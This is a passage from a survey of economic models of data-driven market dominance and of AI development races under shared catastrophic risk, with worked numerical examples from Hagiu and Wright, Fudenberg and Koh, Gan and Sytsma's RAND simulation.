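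The model assumes that data from the first market are useful in the second, and the domino effect depends on this. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, describe a case where this assumption may not have held. The start-up x.ai offered an AI agent that arranged meetings by email. Google, with its email and calendar services, looked like a formidable rival. But x.ai's founder, Dennis Mortensen, said that Google had no relevant data, because none of its records showed people negotiating with a software agent. Mortensen had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is a reasonable one for AI developers too, because years of search queries are different from records of people working with an agent.

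### Data that make the product better

In Hagiu and Wright's model, an incumbent and an entrant, neither of which does any research, compete for the same customers in each period. A product is worth its basic value s plus f(N), the value of what the firm has learned from N periods of sales. Both firms set a price, all the customers choose the better deal, and only the winner learns anything that period.

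Since a sale brings in data as well as money, a firm may be willing to sell below cost. It will give up at most the extra later profit it would earn by winning this period instead of losing it. That amount depends on who would win the later periods, so Hagiu and Wright work backwards from the point where neither firm has anything left to learn.

The answer is fairly simple. Imagine that a firm wins every period from now on, and take an average of what its data would add to the product's value in each of them. Later periods count for less, by a discount factor δ per period. This gives

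W = (1 − δ)[f(N) + δf(N + 1) + δ²f(N + 2) + …].

The entrant wins every period if its basic product is better than the incumbent's by at least the incumbent's W minus the entrant's W. Otherwise the incumbent wins every period. If both firms have the same learning function, the incumbent's extra data give it an advantage. But an entrant that learns faster, or can keep learning for longer, may have the higher W even with no data.

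### The same head start on two learning curves

Suppose the incumbent has sold for four periods and the entrant hasn't sold anything. On one learning curve, each period's data add 10 to the product's value for the first four periods and nothing after that. On the other, they add 10 every period forever. The two curves are identical for the first four periods, so on both, the incumbent's data make its product worth 40 more today.

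Let δ be 0.9. On the flattening curve, the incumbent's W is 40, since it has nothing more to learn. The entrant would go from 0 to 10, 20, 30 and then 40, for a weighted average of about 31, so it wins if its basic product is better by just over 9. On the rising curve, both firms would keep learning at the same pace, so their averages are 40 apart and the entrant needs an advantage of 40.

Now suppose that both firms unexpectedly get equal amounts of extra data from elsewhere. The incumbent always has four more periods' worth of data than the entrant.

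| Data held by incumbent and entrant, in periods of sales | Product gap, flattening curve | Entrant needs, flattening curve | Product gap, rising curve | Entrant needs, rising curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 40 | 9.0 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 and 1 | 30 | 5.6 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 and 2 | 20 | 2.9 | 40 | 40 |
| 7 and 3 | 10 | 1.0 | 40 | 40 |
| 8 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The head start keeps its full value on the rising curve, but it gradually becomes worthless on the flattening curve, even though the incumbent still has more data.

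Prices explain the difference in the first row. Suppose the entrant's basic product is better by 10. On the flattening curve, its product is at first worth 30 less than the incumbent's, so it has to sell at 30 below cost. It sells at 20 below cost in the next period, then 10 below, then at cost, and in every later period it charges 10 above cost. After discounting, it loses about 56 and then earns about 66, so the plan is profitable. The incumbent doesn't match these prices because more data would be useless to it, so it has no reason to sell at a loss.

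On the rising curve, the same entrant doesn't discount at all. Winning one period would lower the advantage it needs from 40 to 30, which is still more than it has, so it would lose the next period anyway. The incumbent therefore keeps the market at a profitable price.

If both products had to be free, the entrant couldn't pay customers to accept a worse product. Customers would compare only what the products are worth today, so the entrant would need an advantage of 40 on either curve. The flattening curve therefore helps the entrant much less when the entrant can't undercut the incumbent.

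In this model, when firms can set prices freely, the winner is always the one whose product creates more value over time, including the value of what it will learn. Dominance therefore doesn't mean the wrong firm has won. Customers may not benefit much, though, because the winner only has to beat the loser's offer and can keep the rest of what its data are worth.

### Reading the shape of a learning curve

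A real learning curve may be S-shaped, with additional data almost useless at first, then very useful, then almost useless again. Before either firm reaches the steep part, their relative position depends on how much more data each needs to get there. An entrant with less data can be ahead if its algorithm needs fewer examples before it starts to work.

A technical breakthrough that reduces the data both firms need can help either the incumbent or the entrant. If neither has reached the steep part of the learning curve, the incumbent, which gets there first, does so sooner, and its advantage grows. If both are on the steep part, the entrant catches up sooner.

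Measuring a product's accuracy can also understate how much its value grows with more data. Mobileye makes systems that warn drivers of collisions. Hagiu and Wright think the systems' accuracy would rise quickly to 90 percent with a moderate amount of driving data and then flatten, because reaching 99 percent takes much more data and 99.99 percent takes more still. But drivers care a great deal about the last fraction of a percent, so the systems' value could keep climbing steeply long after their accuracy seems to have levelled off. This depends on how serious the rare failures are; one wrong film recommendation in a hundred does little harm.

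Hagiu and Wright add two conditions that the curve doesn't show. The data must stay relevant for long enough to be worth accumulating, and rivals must not be able to copy the improvements by looking at the product. For example, rivals can easily copy a better button, but they can't see how a call centre has learned to decide which staff should take the difficult calls.

### One customer's data or everybody's

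Within-user learning gives the same condition for winning as across-user learning, but profits can differ greatly. One example uses the flattening curve again, with equally good basic products, an incumbent that has four periods of data, and an entrant that has none.

If the firms learn across users, the incumbent can charge 40 above cost forever, worth 400 after discounting, because a customer who left would get a product worth 40 less and wouldn't noticeably improve it. If the firms learn within users, a customer who left could train the entrant's product alone. The product would be worth 40 less in the first period, then 30, 20 and 10 less in the next three, for a total loss of about 90 after discounting. The incumbent would lose the customer if it charged more than that above cost over the customer's lifetime.

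Data network effects are worth more to a leader than the switching costs that come from personal data, at least when customers think ahead. Hagiu and Wright think the strongest position combines both.

Some AI products have within-user learning. Hagiu gives the example of a company's customised version of ChatGPT, which improves as the company's staff use it but does not improve the general model. The customised version's improvement makes it harder for the company to switch to a competitor such as Anthropic's Claude.

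### What customers expect of one another

In the examples so far, customers have had no reason to care what other customers choose. Even with across-user learning, a customer who can switch freely next period only needs to compare today's offers. But if a product learns while people are using it, its value today depends on how many others join today.

Suppose the product gains a full period's learning within that same period. If customers settle on whichever choice is best for them as a group, the entrant on the flattening curve needs an advantage of only 5.6. If they all expect each other to stay with the incumbent, the entrant needs 9.0. An entrant with an advantage of 7 would then lose, even though customers would have been better off if they had all switched. On the rising curve, the same expectation raises the required advantage from 40 to 50.

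Customers' expectations about which product others will choose can matter even when the products are free and people can switch at any time. Suppose a search engine learns both from all its users and from each user's own history. Someone who starts with the less popular engine must either stay and miss the improvements that come from having more users, or switch later and train the other engine from scratch. It is therefore safer to start with the engine that others are expected to choose. If the engine learned in only one of these ways, expectations wouldn't affect the result. Hagiu and Wright conclude that Google probably has a network effect over Bing, even though Bing is free to try.

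In their policy article, Hagiu and Wright nevertheless expect this to matter less than it does for products like games consoles. People buy a console partly because they expect their friends to buy the same one, but few people choose a service because they expect its data to improve it. They tend to judge the products as they are now and so underestimate how much further ahead the incumbent would get, which helps the entrant. But short-sightedness does not clearly help one side. Hagiu's later slides mention that short-sighted users favour the incumbent if a product learns from its current users.

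### Bidding for an extra dataset

Followers can buy data as well as collect it from users, which is one of Hagiu and Wright's reasons for thinking that a data lead is fragile. Dong, Elzayn and colleagues (2019), in *Equilibrium Characterization for Data Acquisition Games*, study what happens when the leader can buy the same data.

Two firms sell a service based on machine learning, and they err less often as they get more data. If customers switch firms after every mistake, a service that is right 99.99 percent of the time gets 99 percent of the market against one that is right 99 percent of the time. In the simplest case, a firm's share of the market equals its share of the data, which is the contest function from patent races with data in place of effort.

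Suppose the market is worth 100, the leader has 60 units of data and the follower has 40, and 20 more units are for sale at a fixed price. Only one firm can have them, and if both want to buy, a coin toss decides. Buying the data would raise the leader's market share from 60 to 66.7 percent, or the follower's from 40 to 50 percent. Both firms try to buy at any price up to 10, and neither does above 16.7.

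At prices in between, both firms may end up bidding for data that neither would have wanted without a rival, much as in an arms race. At a price of 12, for example, the leader would keep revenue of 60 and the follower 40 if neither bought. If both try to buy, they can expect 52.3 and 35.7 after paying. But if one firm tries to buy, the other is better off trying too, because a leader that stood aside would be left with 50 and a follower with 33.3.

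On average, the gap narrows. When both firms try to buy, the leader's expected share falls from 60 percent to 58.3 percent, because 20 more units would increase the follower's data by half but the leader's by only a third. Dong and colleagues find that the gap tends to narrow in every equilibrium of the game, however fiercely the firms compete, including when the seller supplies both.

The coin toss matters because both firms have the same amount at stake. Their revenues add up to 100 whichever firm gets the data, so getting the data rather than letting the rival have them is worth the same to each firm, 16.7. In an auction, both would bid up to that amount, and neither would have an advantage. If dominance also raised the firms' joint profits, for example by ending a price war, the leader would outbid the follower, as in Vickers's account of successive patents. The game therefore gives only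 weak support to the idea that followers can buy their way back.

The model also ends after one purchase. The extra customers a firm wins don't supply it with more data, and Dong and colleagues leave that feedback for later work. Customers in the model would prefer the leader to get the dataset, because most of them would then have the most accurate service. But a leader without a rival would have no reason to buy it.

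### What separates the two theories

Both main models usually end with one firm serving everybody. In Hagiu and Wright's model, this would happen even if no firm learned anything, because all customers have the same tastes and choose the same offer. Their dispute with Prüfer and Schottmüller is about whether the firm with the early data is the one that wins.

Their claim about ordinary network effects also comes from outside their model. It rests mostly on observations about real markets, such as how easy it often is to buy data or do without them. For instance, the start-up VAAK trained software to spot shoplifters on 100,000 hours of shop footage, but other start-ups can get similar footage. Prüfer and Schottmüller instead assume that a rival can hire away the leader's engineers, but that the leader keeps its data and nobody else has a substitute. Each description fits some products. Data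 could also lead to dominance under broad conditions while protecting a leader less than a telephone network would.

The models also differ in how a challenger can compete. Hagiu and Wright's entrant can attract customers by pricing below cost, then recoup the loss through the data they generate. Prüfer and Schottmüller's follower can only improve its product, which its lack of data makes expensive. However, Hagiu and Wright's firms learn automatically and at no cost, so their model can't represent a leader that stops doing research or a follower that gives up on it.

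In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, firms pay for research but get their data for free, which Hagiu doubts is common. He thinks only a few products, such as Google's search engine and Spotify, have strong feedback loops that run by themselves. Most firms must have people work on the data or ask users for help, as chatbot companies do when they ask for a thumbs up or down. If collecting useful data is expensive, the leader's cost advantage is smaller than it looks.

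The most important assumption is probably about whether quality has a limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller assume it doesn't, and they acknowledge that their mechanism would weaken if it did. A limit would let the follower catch up, as in older models of learning-by-doing, where costs can fall only so far and any firm that keeps selling eventually reaches the same minimum.

In their example, if neither product can improve by more than 1.5 from where it started, the leader reaches that ceiling in round 5, with 83 percent of the market. The leader can't improve further, but the follower still finds it worthwhile to do so, and each improvement brings it more users and makes the next one cheaper. It adds 0.17, then 0.20, then 0.24, and draws level on its fourth turn. With a ceiling of 2, the leader would have taken the whole market before reaching it. Whether the lead lasts therefore depends on whether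 the leader can take the whole market before it reaches the ceiling, and that depends on how steep and how long the product's learning curve is.

Diminishing returns to data may not be enough to let a follower catch up. *Competing Bandits* (2020) objects that economists such as Varian consider diminishing returns for a firm learning in isolation. In its model, firms with learning algorithms compete for users and sometimes have to try options that may turn out badly in order to learn. Experimenting can lower a firm's quality and drive away so many users that it has too few left to learn from, while competition magnifies a rival's data advantage until the rival has most of the market. The follower may therefore never collect enough data to reach the point where the leader's extra data makes little difference. Diminishing returns help a follower only if it can keep some users, or raise enough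 money to buy them, until it reaches that point.

Two models written with language models in mind also differ on whether a data lead will last. In *Beyond Private or Public* (2025), small initial differences can tip the market to one firm, but only if data network effects are stronger than a threshold. A data lead is easier to overcome in *Safety vs. Performance* (2024), where a newcomer can enter with much less data than the incumbent has. This is partly because a well-known company risks more damage to its reputation if its model behaves badly, so it has to give more weight to safety, while a newcomer faces less scrutiny and can concentrate on performance.

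## Theory of spending races when everyone shares the risk of catastrophe

The loser of a patent race or a contest over users' data loses only money. An AI catastrophe would hurt every developer, whichever of them caused it, so each has some reason to slow down and to want its rivals to slow down too. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team's capability is set by chance, and the team chooses only how safe to be. In more recent models, developers also choose how hard to work on capability, and in some they can respond to each other during the race.

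### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger fraction goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

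Bigger budgets always make AGI arrive sooner, but they make it safer only if the number of firms is below a critical value. Above that value, they make it more dangerous. A simplified example shows how this can happen.

Each firm spends a share φ of its budget on speed and the rest on safety. Doubling its spending on speed doubles its rate of success, and if it wins, the probability of catastrophe is φ. Safe AGI gives the winner a payoff of 1 and the other firms 0, while a catastrophe gives every firm −1. Firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. A firm that spent everything on speed would take an average of 10 years to reach AGI with a small budget and one year with a large budget.

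| Firms | Risk of catastrophe, small budgets | Risk of catastrophe, large budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| 10 | 29.1% | 30.8% |

A winner gains 1 with probability 1 − φ and loses 1 with probability φ, so winning is worth 1 − 2φ on average. A firm's rate of success is proportional to φ, so its expected gain from winning is proportional to φ(1 − 2φ), and the marginal gain from speed is 1 − 4φ. More speed also ends the race sooner, so the firm loses the payoff it expected from continuing. Each firm increases its speed until the marginal gain equals this loss, so its expected payoff from the race in equilibrium is 1 − 4φ. This payoff is positive with one or two firms, zero with three and negative with more.

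When the payoff is positive, firms want the race to end, and impatience leads them to favor speed. A larger budget shortens the wait, so they can be more careful. When the payoff is negative, firms want the race to last as long as possible, so they hold back. A larger budget means the race will end soon whatever they do, so they gain less from holding back.

Firms in the model may race even when they expect a loss, because quitting would be worse. With four firms and large budgets, each expects to lose 0.08. A firm that quit would expect to lose 0.24, because the others could still cause a catastrophe and it would no longer have a chance of winning. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the model's creators, gives the same explanation in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. According to the article, this helps to explain why some AI executives warn about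 the technology while investing billions in it.

### How much a small lead matters

The temptation to cut safety also depends on how much a small improvement in performance raises the chance of winning. A contest function can represent this with an exponent m, where a developer with performance x has probability xᵐ/(xᵐ + yᵐ) of beating a rival with performance y. When m is high, a developer with slightly better performance is almost certain to win.

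If m is 1, improving performance by 1 percent raises the chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points when the rivals are level and by 0.24 points when one is 50 percent ahead, so it hardly matters whether they know who is ahead. If m is 10, the same improvement raises the chance by 2.5 points when they are level but only 0.17 points when one is 50 percent ahead. Rivals then have a much stronger reason to sacrifice safety if they discover that they are level than if they discover a large gap.

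This helps to explain why Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found public knowledge of capabilities riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe consider a different choice: when to use a risky technology. Waiting gives both sides time to learn more about it, which is probably why a larger gap between the rivals makes their race safer only if the rivalry is mild. A mild rival that is far behind will let the leader take its time. A bitter rival gets almost nothing if the leader wins, so it is tempted by even a poor gamble, and the further behind it is, the less it knows about the technology when it gambles.

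### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which a worse possible catastrophe doesn't make developers more careful.

Suppose two countries can deploy AGI, the first to do so gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent whichever goes first. If each country loses 50 in a catastrophe, deploying first is worth 70 on average and letting the rival go first is worth −10. If each loses 5,000, the figures are −920 and −1,000. Deploying first is better by 80 in both cases, because a country's expected loss from catastrophe is the same whichever country goes first.

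The cancellation holds only if the rival will deploy anyway and its system is just as dangerous. If the rival were careful enough to halve the risk, letting it go first would be worth −500 with the larger catastrophe, and waiting would be much better. The size of the catastrophe also matters if waiting leads the rival to wait too.

### Racing until somebody stops

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have written two papers on when one firm's restraint leads to another's. In *Racing to Ruin*, each of two firms decides only when to stop development for good. Each firm improves its technology at the same steady pace until it stops. Disaster can strike only while at least one firm is still developing, so once both have stopped, they can safely keep earning from what they have built.

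Another year of development raises a firm's profit but puts all its later profits at risk. If the rival made no further progress, the firm would therefore continue as long as its annual rate of profit growth exceeded the hazard, the annual rate at which disaster strikes.

For example, suppose the firms share a market of fixed size, and each year of head start multiplies a firm's odds of winning a customer by about 1.5. For a firm level with its rival, pulling ahead would raise profit at a rate of about 20 percent per year of lead. Suppose also that the hazard starts at zero and rises by 2 percentage points with every year of development, so that it reaches 20 percent after 10 years.

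Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm will continue past that point. If one stops, the other sees it at once and has no reason to continue, so a firm that stops knows it won't fall behind. By that point, the probability of disaster is about 63 percent. The firms have been level throughout, so each still has half the market, and neither has gained anything from the risk. Each kept going because at every moment it stood to gain if its rival was about to stop.

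In every equilibrium of the example, development lasts at least about 3.7 years and at most 10. The minimum is how long a firm would continue if its rival never started. By then, it would have most of the market and little left to gain, and the probability of disaster would be 13 percent.

The upper limit depends on firms seeing each other stop. If firms learn late that a rival has stopped, each would prefer to stop second, and with a long enough delay there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Both firms also race until disaster strikes if trust is low, meaning that each thinks it fairly likely that its rival would never stop under any circumstances. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can backfire, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may wait for confirmation instead of stopping first.

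### Racing or keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any time and resume after a pause. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, below firms' maximum development speed of 1. Disaster cannot strike while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, it can, and the hazard may rise as the leader moves further ahead of safety. A firm that pauses there remains dangerous until safety catches up, because the danger comes from having the system rather than building it.

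Suppose two firms start level with each other and with safety research. Each can race, which means developing at full speed, or pace, which means developing exactly as fast as safety research. Racing raises a firm's own profit at rate a and lowers its rival's at rate b, so if both race, each firm's profit grows at a − b.

If they pace, profits grow at g(a − b) and there is no risk. With a discount rate of r, a profit that starts at 1 a year is then worth

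1/(r − g(a − b)).

If they race, profits grow faster, but a hazard h reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. Racing is worth

1/(r + h − (a − b)).

Racing is worth more when its denominator is smaller, which is when

h < (1 − g)(a − b).

Here h is the effective hazard. If the true hazard changes during the race, h is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

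With g = 0.5 and a − b = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.1, or roughly a 10 percent chance of disaster a year. At a discount rate of 25 percent, pacing is worth 6.7 times the starting annual profit. Racing is worth 10 times that profit if the hazard is 0.05, but only 5 times if it is 0.15. Below the cutoff, the firms can't keep pacing, because either one can do better by racing alone. Its rival can at most keep up, so the firm that races gets at least what it would if both raced.

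Above the cutoff, both firms prefer pacing, but they may race anyway. If a rival will race regardless, a leader that slows to the speed of safety research loses (1 − g)a in profit growth and avoids the hazard h. The rival's progress costs the leader b either way, so b doesn't affect the choice. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of (1 − g)a. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, this limit is 0.15. Between the cutoff of 0.1 and the limit of 0.15, the firms may end up either pacing or racing. Above 0.15, racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium.

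In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this middle range, if the leader slows down until its rival draws level while the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced throughout. This small loss is enough to keep the leader racing.

### Why the follower never slows down

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always develops at full speed. Only the leader's capability creates danger, so the follower can catch up and earn more without adding any risk. If the follower slowed down, the leader would be less willing to wait, because the two firms can't pace together until they are level.

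If the leader is not too far ahead of safety research, it pauses or advances only as fast as that research until the follower catches up, and then both advance at that speed. The leader gives up its advantage for a safer future. If safety research is too far behind, the leader races forever, because waiting would mean giving up too much and would still leave it exposed to disaster.

This follower behaves very differently from the discouraged followers in patent races, mainly because development costs nothing in this model. A firm that is behind can't save money by giving up, and even a distant second earns more with better technology. If staying near the frontier costs billions, a follower might quit instead of catching up.

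Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the hazard above the safety level is constant, the two cutoffs fall from 0.1 to 0.02 and from 0.15 to 0.03. Faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, but a firm gains much less from racing when the safe speed is already close to the maximum.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose a firm's new systems earn profits, create danger and become visible to its rival only after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead that it keeps even after the rival notices and starts racing too. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.12, the threat of a future race can sustain pacing if the delay is at most about 3.2 years. With a hazard of 0.105, just above the cutoff, the longest delay that allows pacing is about 8 months.

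### Three labs and a shared hazard

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how fast a real race would be, which Fudenberg and Koh don't attempt. His estimates cover a period he calls takeoff, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Three labs each divide their computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research gets 5 percent, each lab chooses a constant share for capability research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and better models make research more productive. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs' future earnings.

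Going slower gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but the labs also spend longer with dangerous systems. Gan calls the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay the "value of a month."

A single lab compares this with the gain from arriving a month earlier. If the three labs are level, a month's head start raises a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize from 33.3 to about 35 percent. The prize is worth three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, so the better odds add 2.5 percent to the lab's expected payoff. Having the money a month sooner adds another 0.25 percent.

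The lab's own system causes a third of the total hazard, so the lab counts only a third of the hazard that would follow if all three sped up. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the hazard by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all three, no lab's odds of winning change, and the labs count the whole hazard. They then accept a month of delay for a reduction of 0.25 percent.

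Gan separates the contest from the shared hazard by removing each in turn. Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize when the contest is removed. Removing the hazard externality makes each lab take into account all the danger its own research creates.

| Conditions | Reduction in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
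|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement from a common rule. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the contest accounts for only the fall from 33 to 6 percent, or 39 percent of the improvement. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as large a reduction in hazard to give up any advantage, including its better odds of winning the prize. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the improvement.

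### How much of this is assumption

The 18 months is an input to the model, not a prediction. Gan takes it, along with the 75 percent probability of catastrophe, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, and sets how strongly the prize depends on arriving early to match that share. The model's results are the 69 months and the division between the two forces.

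The race depends heavily on how much arriving early is assumed to matter. If it mattered half as much, racing labs would use only 8 percent of their computing power for capability research and take 29 months. If it mattered twice as much, they would use 95 percent, which is everything except the safety share, and take less than 15 months.

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, and the other inputs were adjusted to match, the common rule would lower the probability to 3.8 percent. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, takeoff would then last about 48 months instead of 69. The contest would explain only 44 percent of the improvement on average. If takeoff at full speed took less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would produce the assumed behaviour.

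A more basic assumption is that slowing down helps at all. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only lengthen their exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow them down. The result that labs move faster when racing than under a common rule is therefore more reliable than any of the exact figures, but it holds only if extra time makes AI safer.

More safety work doesn't remove the incentive to race. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs put all the rest into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. If the labs also followed a common rule on research, the probability would be 4 percent.

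One lab also achieves little by slowing down alone. If it adopts the common rule's research share, the other two reduce their shares only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors reach a more hopeful result. In their model, rivals slow down when one firm can credibly commit to caution. In Gan's model, a small reduction by one lab could make its rivals speed up if the prize were less valuable.

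### What happens if labs publish everything

Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. The contest would disappear, and labs would slow to the common rule's pace.

Publishing findings would also change how a lab weighs danger against time. When findings are private, extra research by one of three labs brings its own arrival forward by, say, three weeks. If all findings are public and the three labs contribute equally to a shared frontier, the same research brings everyone's arrival forward by one week. The research still adds as much to the total hazard, so the lab takes on three times as much danger for each week it gains, which is the same trade-off the industry as a whole faces.

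Armstrong and colleagues warned that openness could be dangerous, but in their model teams learn how capable their rivals are without becoming more capable. In Gan's model, publication gives rivals the capability itself. Easy copying removes the reason to invest in getting ahead, as it does in step-by-step models of innovation, but here the lower investment is an advantage because the research is dangerous.

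The result holds only if labs publish all their research immediately. A lab that can delay publication for a few months has a head start for that long, and one that keeps some research private again has a reason to race. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could also use the findings.

### Data feedback as a fixed reward for going first

Serving users does not improve a developer's AI in any of these models. In Gan's model, serving customers only takes computing power away from research, and the labs ignore what customers pay when they choose their speed. The models differ in what developers can invest and in whether a lead can grow.

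| Model | What a developer chooses | Whether a lead can grow |
|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide a budget between speed and safety | No, because firms choose once |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | How much safety to give up for performance | No, because developers choose once |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | When to stop for good | Only after one firm has stopped |
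| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | How fast to develop, at no cost | Only if the follower slows down, which it never does in the main equilibria |
| Gan | The share of computing power for capability research | Yes, because better models speed up research, but rivals can't react during the race |

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, come closer to including data feedback. Two firms decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first and release it later. If only one releases early and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market (a share k) after its rival enters. Choi et al. attribute this advantage to data feedback, switching costs and the help that a lab's own AI gives its researchers.

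Suppose that testing always reveals whether a system is safe, and that the two firms' systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 40 percent chance that they are unsafe. A firm serving the whole market earns 1 in each of two periods if its system is safe, and loses 2 if it releases an unsafe one. If the firms share the market, they split these gains and losses equally.

If both firms test first, they enter only when it is safe, and each expects to earn 0.3. If k is 0.9, a firm can do better by releasing immediately while its rival tests. It expects to lose 0.2 at first and then earn 0.54, for a total of 0.34. The rival expects only 0.06, so it would rather release early too. Both therefore release untested systems, and each expects only 0.2.

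If k is 0.6, both firms wait. If k is between about 0.67 and 0.83, each firm does whatever it expects the other to do, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out. A stronger data advantage can therefore lead firms to release AI before it is safe, even if both would prefer to wait.

But k is fixed, so it does not depend on how many users the first firm serves or how much it spends on learning from them. The firms choose when to release but not how much to invest, and neither can build on its lead over many rounds. A report by the research organisation RAND does describe feedback between capability, deployment and reinvestment, but it is about when a lead becomes permanent, not how dangerous the race is.

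None of these works combines data feedback, a risk of catastrophe, and investment that developers choose for their own benefit. The literature is growing quickly, so a model with all three may exist elsewhere.

To see what data feedback might change, suppose that in the model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a more capable firm also attracts its rival's users and learns from their data. If the firm gains as much as its rival loses, a and b might rise together, from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.2. The difference between them stays at 0.2, so pacing still becomes possible at a hazard of 0.1, but racing remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 0.2 instead of 0.15. At higher hazards than before, firms could therefore stay in a race that both want to leave. This example treats the data advantage as constant, but a real one might grow with use and make it harder for the follower to catch up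 while the leader waits.

Data feedback could also weaken a limit on research. Gan's common rule moves almost all the computing power from capability research to customers, who end up with about 95 percent of it. If customer use improved the models, some capability progress would continue even with almost no dedicated research. The lab with the most customers would also still have a reason to compete for more.

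## Simulations that join data feedback with reinvested income

A leading developer's users give it data, which improve its AI, and money, which buys hardware to serve more users. Sytsma (2026) simulates both kinds of feedback together in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. A lead becomes a decisive economic advantage when feedback within the economy widens the lead faster than the follower can close it.

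In this RAND report, two economic blocs rather than two companies compete to use AGI that can do any work a person can and always does what its owners want.

### Three gaps that feed one another

The model tracks the gap between the leading bloc and the follower in technology (x), deployment (z) and hardware (h). Technology is how productive a bloc's methods are, deployment is how much work it gives to AI, and hardware is the chips, data centres and power that AI needs. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the blocs are level, 0.1 means the leader is about 10 percent ahead, 0.7 means it has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has about 100 times as much.

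The gaps change each year as follows:

change in x = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

Here y is the gap in income.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | What the technology gap does by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | What the deployment gap does by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | What the hardware gap does by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
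| β | How much a deployment gap adds to the technology gap | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much a technology gap adds to the deployment gap | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much an income gap adds to the hardware gap | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | A temporary head start, which then fades | 0 to 1 |

Data feedback enters through β. If β is 0.2, a leader that deploys 10 percent more AI adds about 0.02 to its technology gap each year. A bloc learns only from AI that it runs, so the smaller of z and h counts. A leader that wants to deploy five times as much AI as the follower but has only twice the hardware learns only from running twice as much. The model has no individual users, so β can't be used to separate data network effects from other kinds of data feedback.

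A negative λ means that the follower catches up, for example through diffusion. When λ is −0.14, a gap halves in five years. Only λx can be positive. If it is, better AI speeds up AI research so much that the technology gap widens without any contribution from deployment.

If investors respond quickly, capital flows to the more productive bloc until the income gap equals x + z, or x + h when hardware is scarce. Sytsma also runs a version in which capital adjusts slowly. This delays the growth of an income gap, but it doesn't change whether a lead grows or shrinks.

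### When deployment and data widen the lead

Suppose that hardware is plentiful, the head start is over, and λx and λz are both negative. Hold the deployment gap at 1 for a moment. It adds β a year to the technology gap, which diffusion erodes at the rate |λx|, so the technology gap settles at β/|λx|. A technology gap can in turn sustain a deployment gap ρ/|λz| times its own size. The original deployment gap of 1 therefore comes back as

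βρ/(λx × λz).

If this is more than 1, the gap is larger after each trip round the loop. The lead therefore grows when

βρ > λx × λz.

Sytsma illustrates the loop with a case called the "development flywheel". Each gap would shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year on its own, but β and ρ are both 0.9, so their product (0.81) exceeds the product of the two shrinkage rates (0.04). When the gaps are equal, each loses 0.2 of its size a year and gains 0.9 from the other, so both grow at a rate of 0.7 a year.

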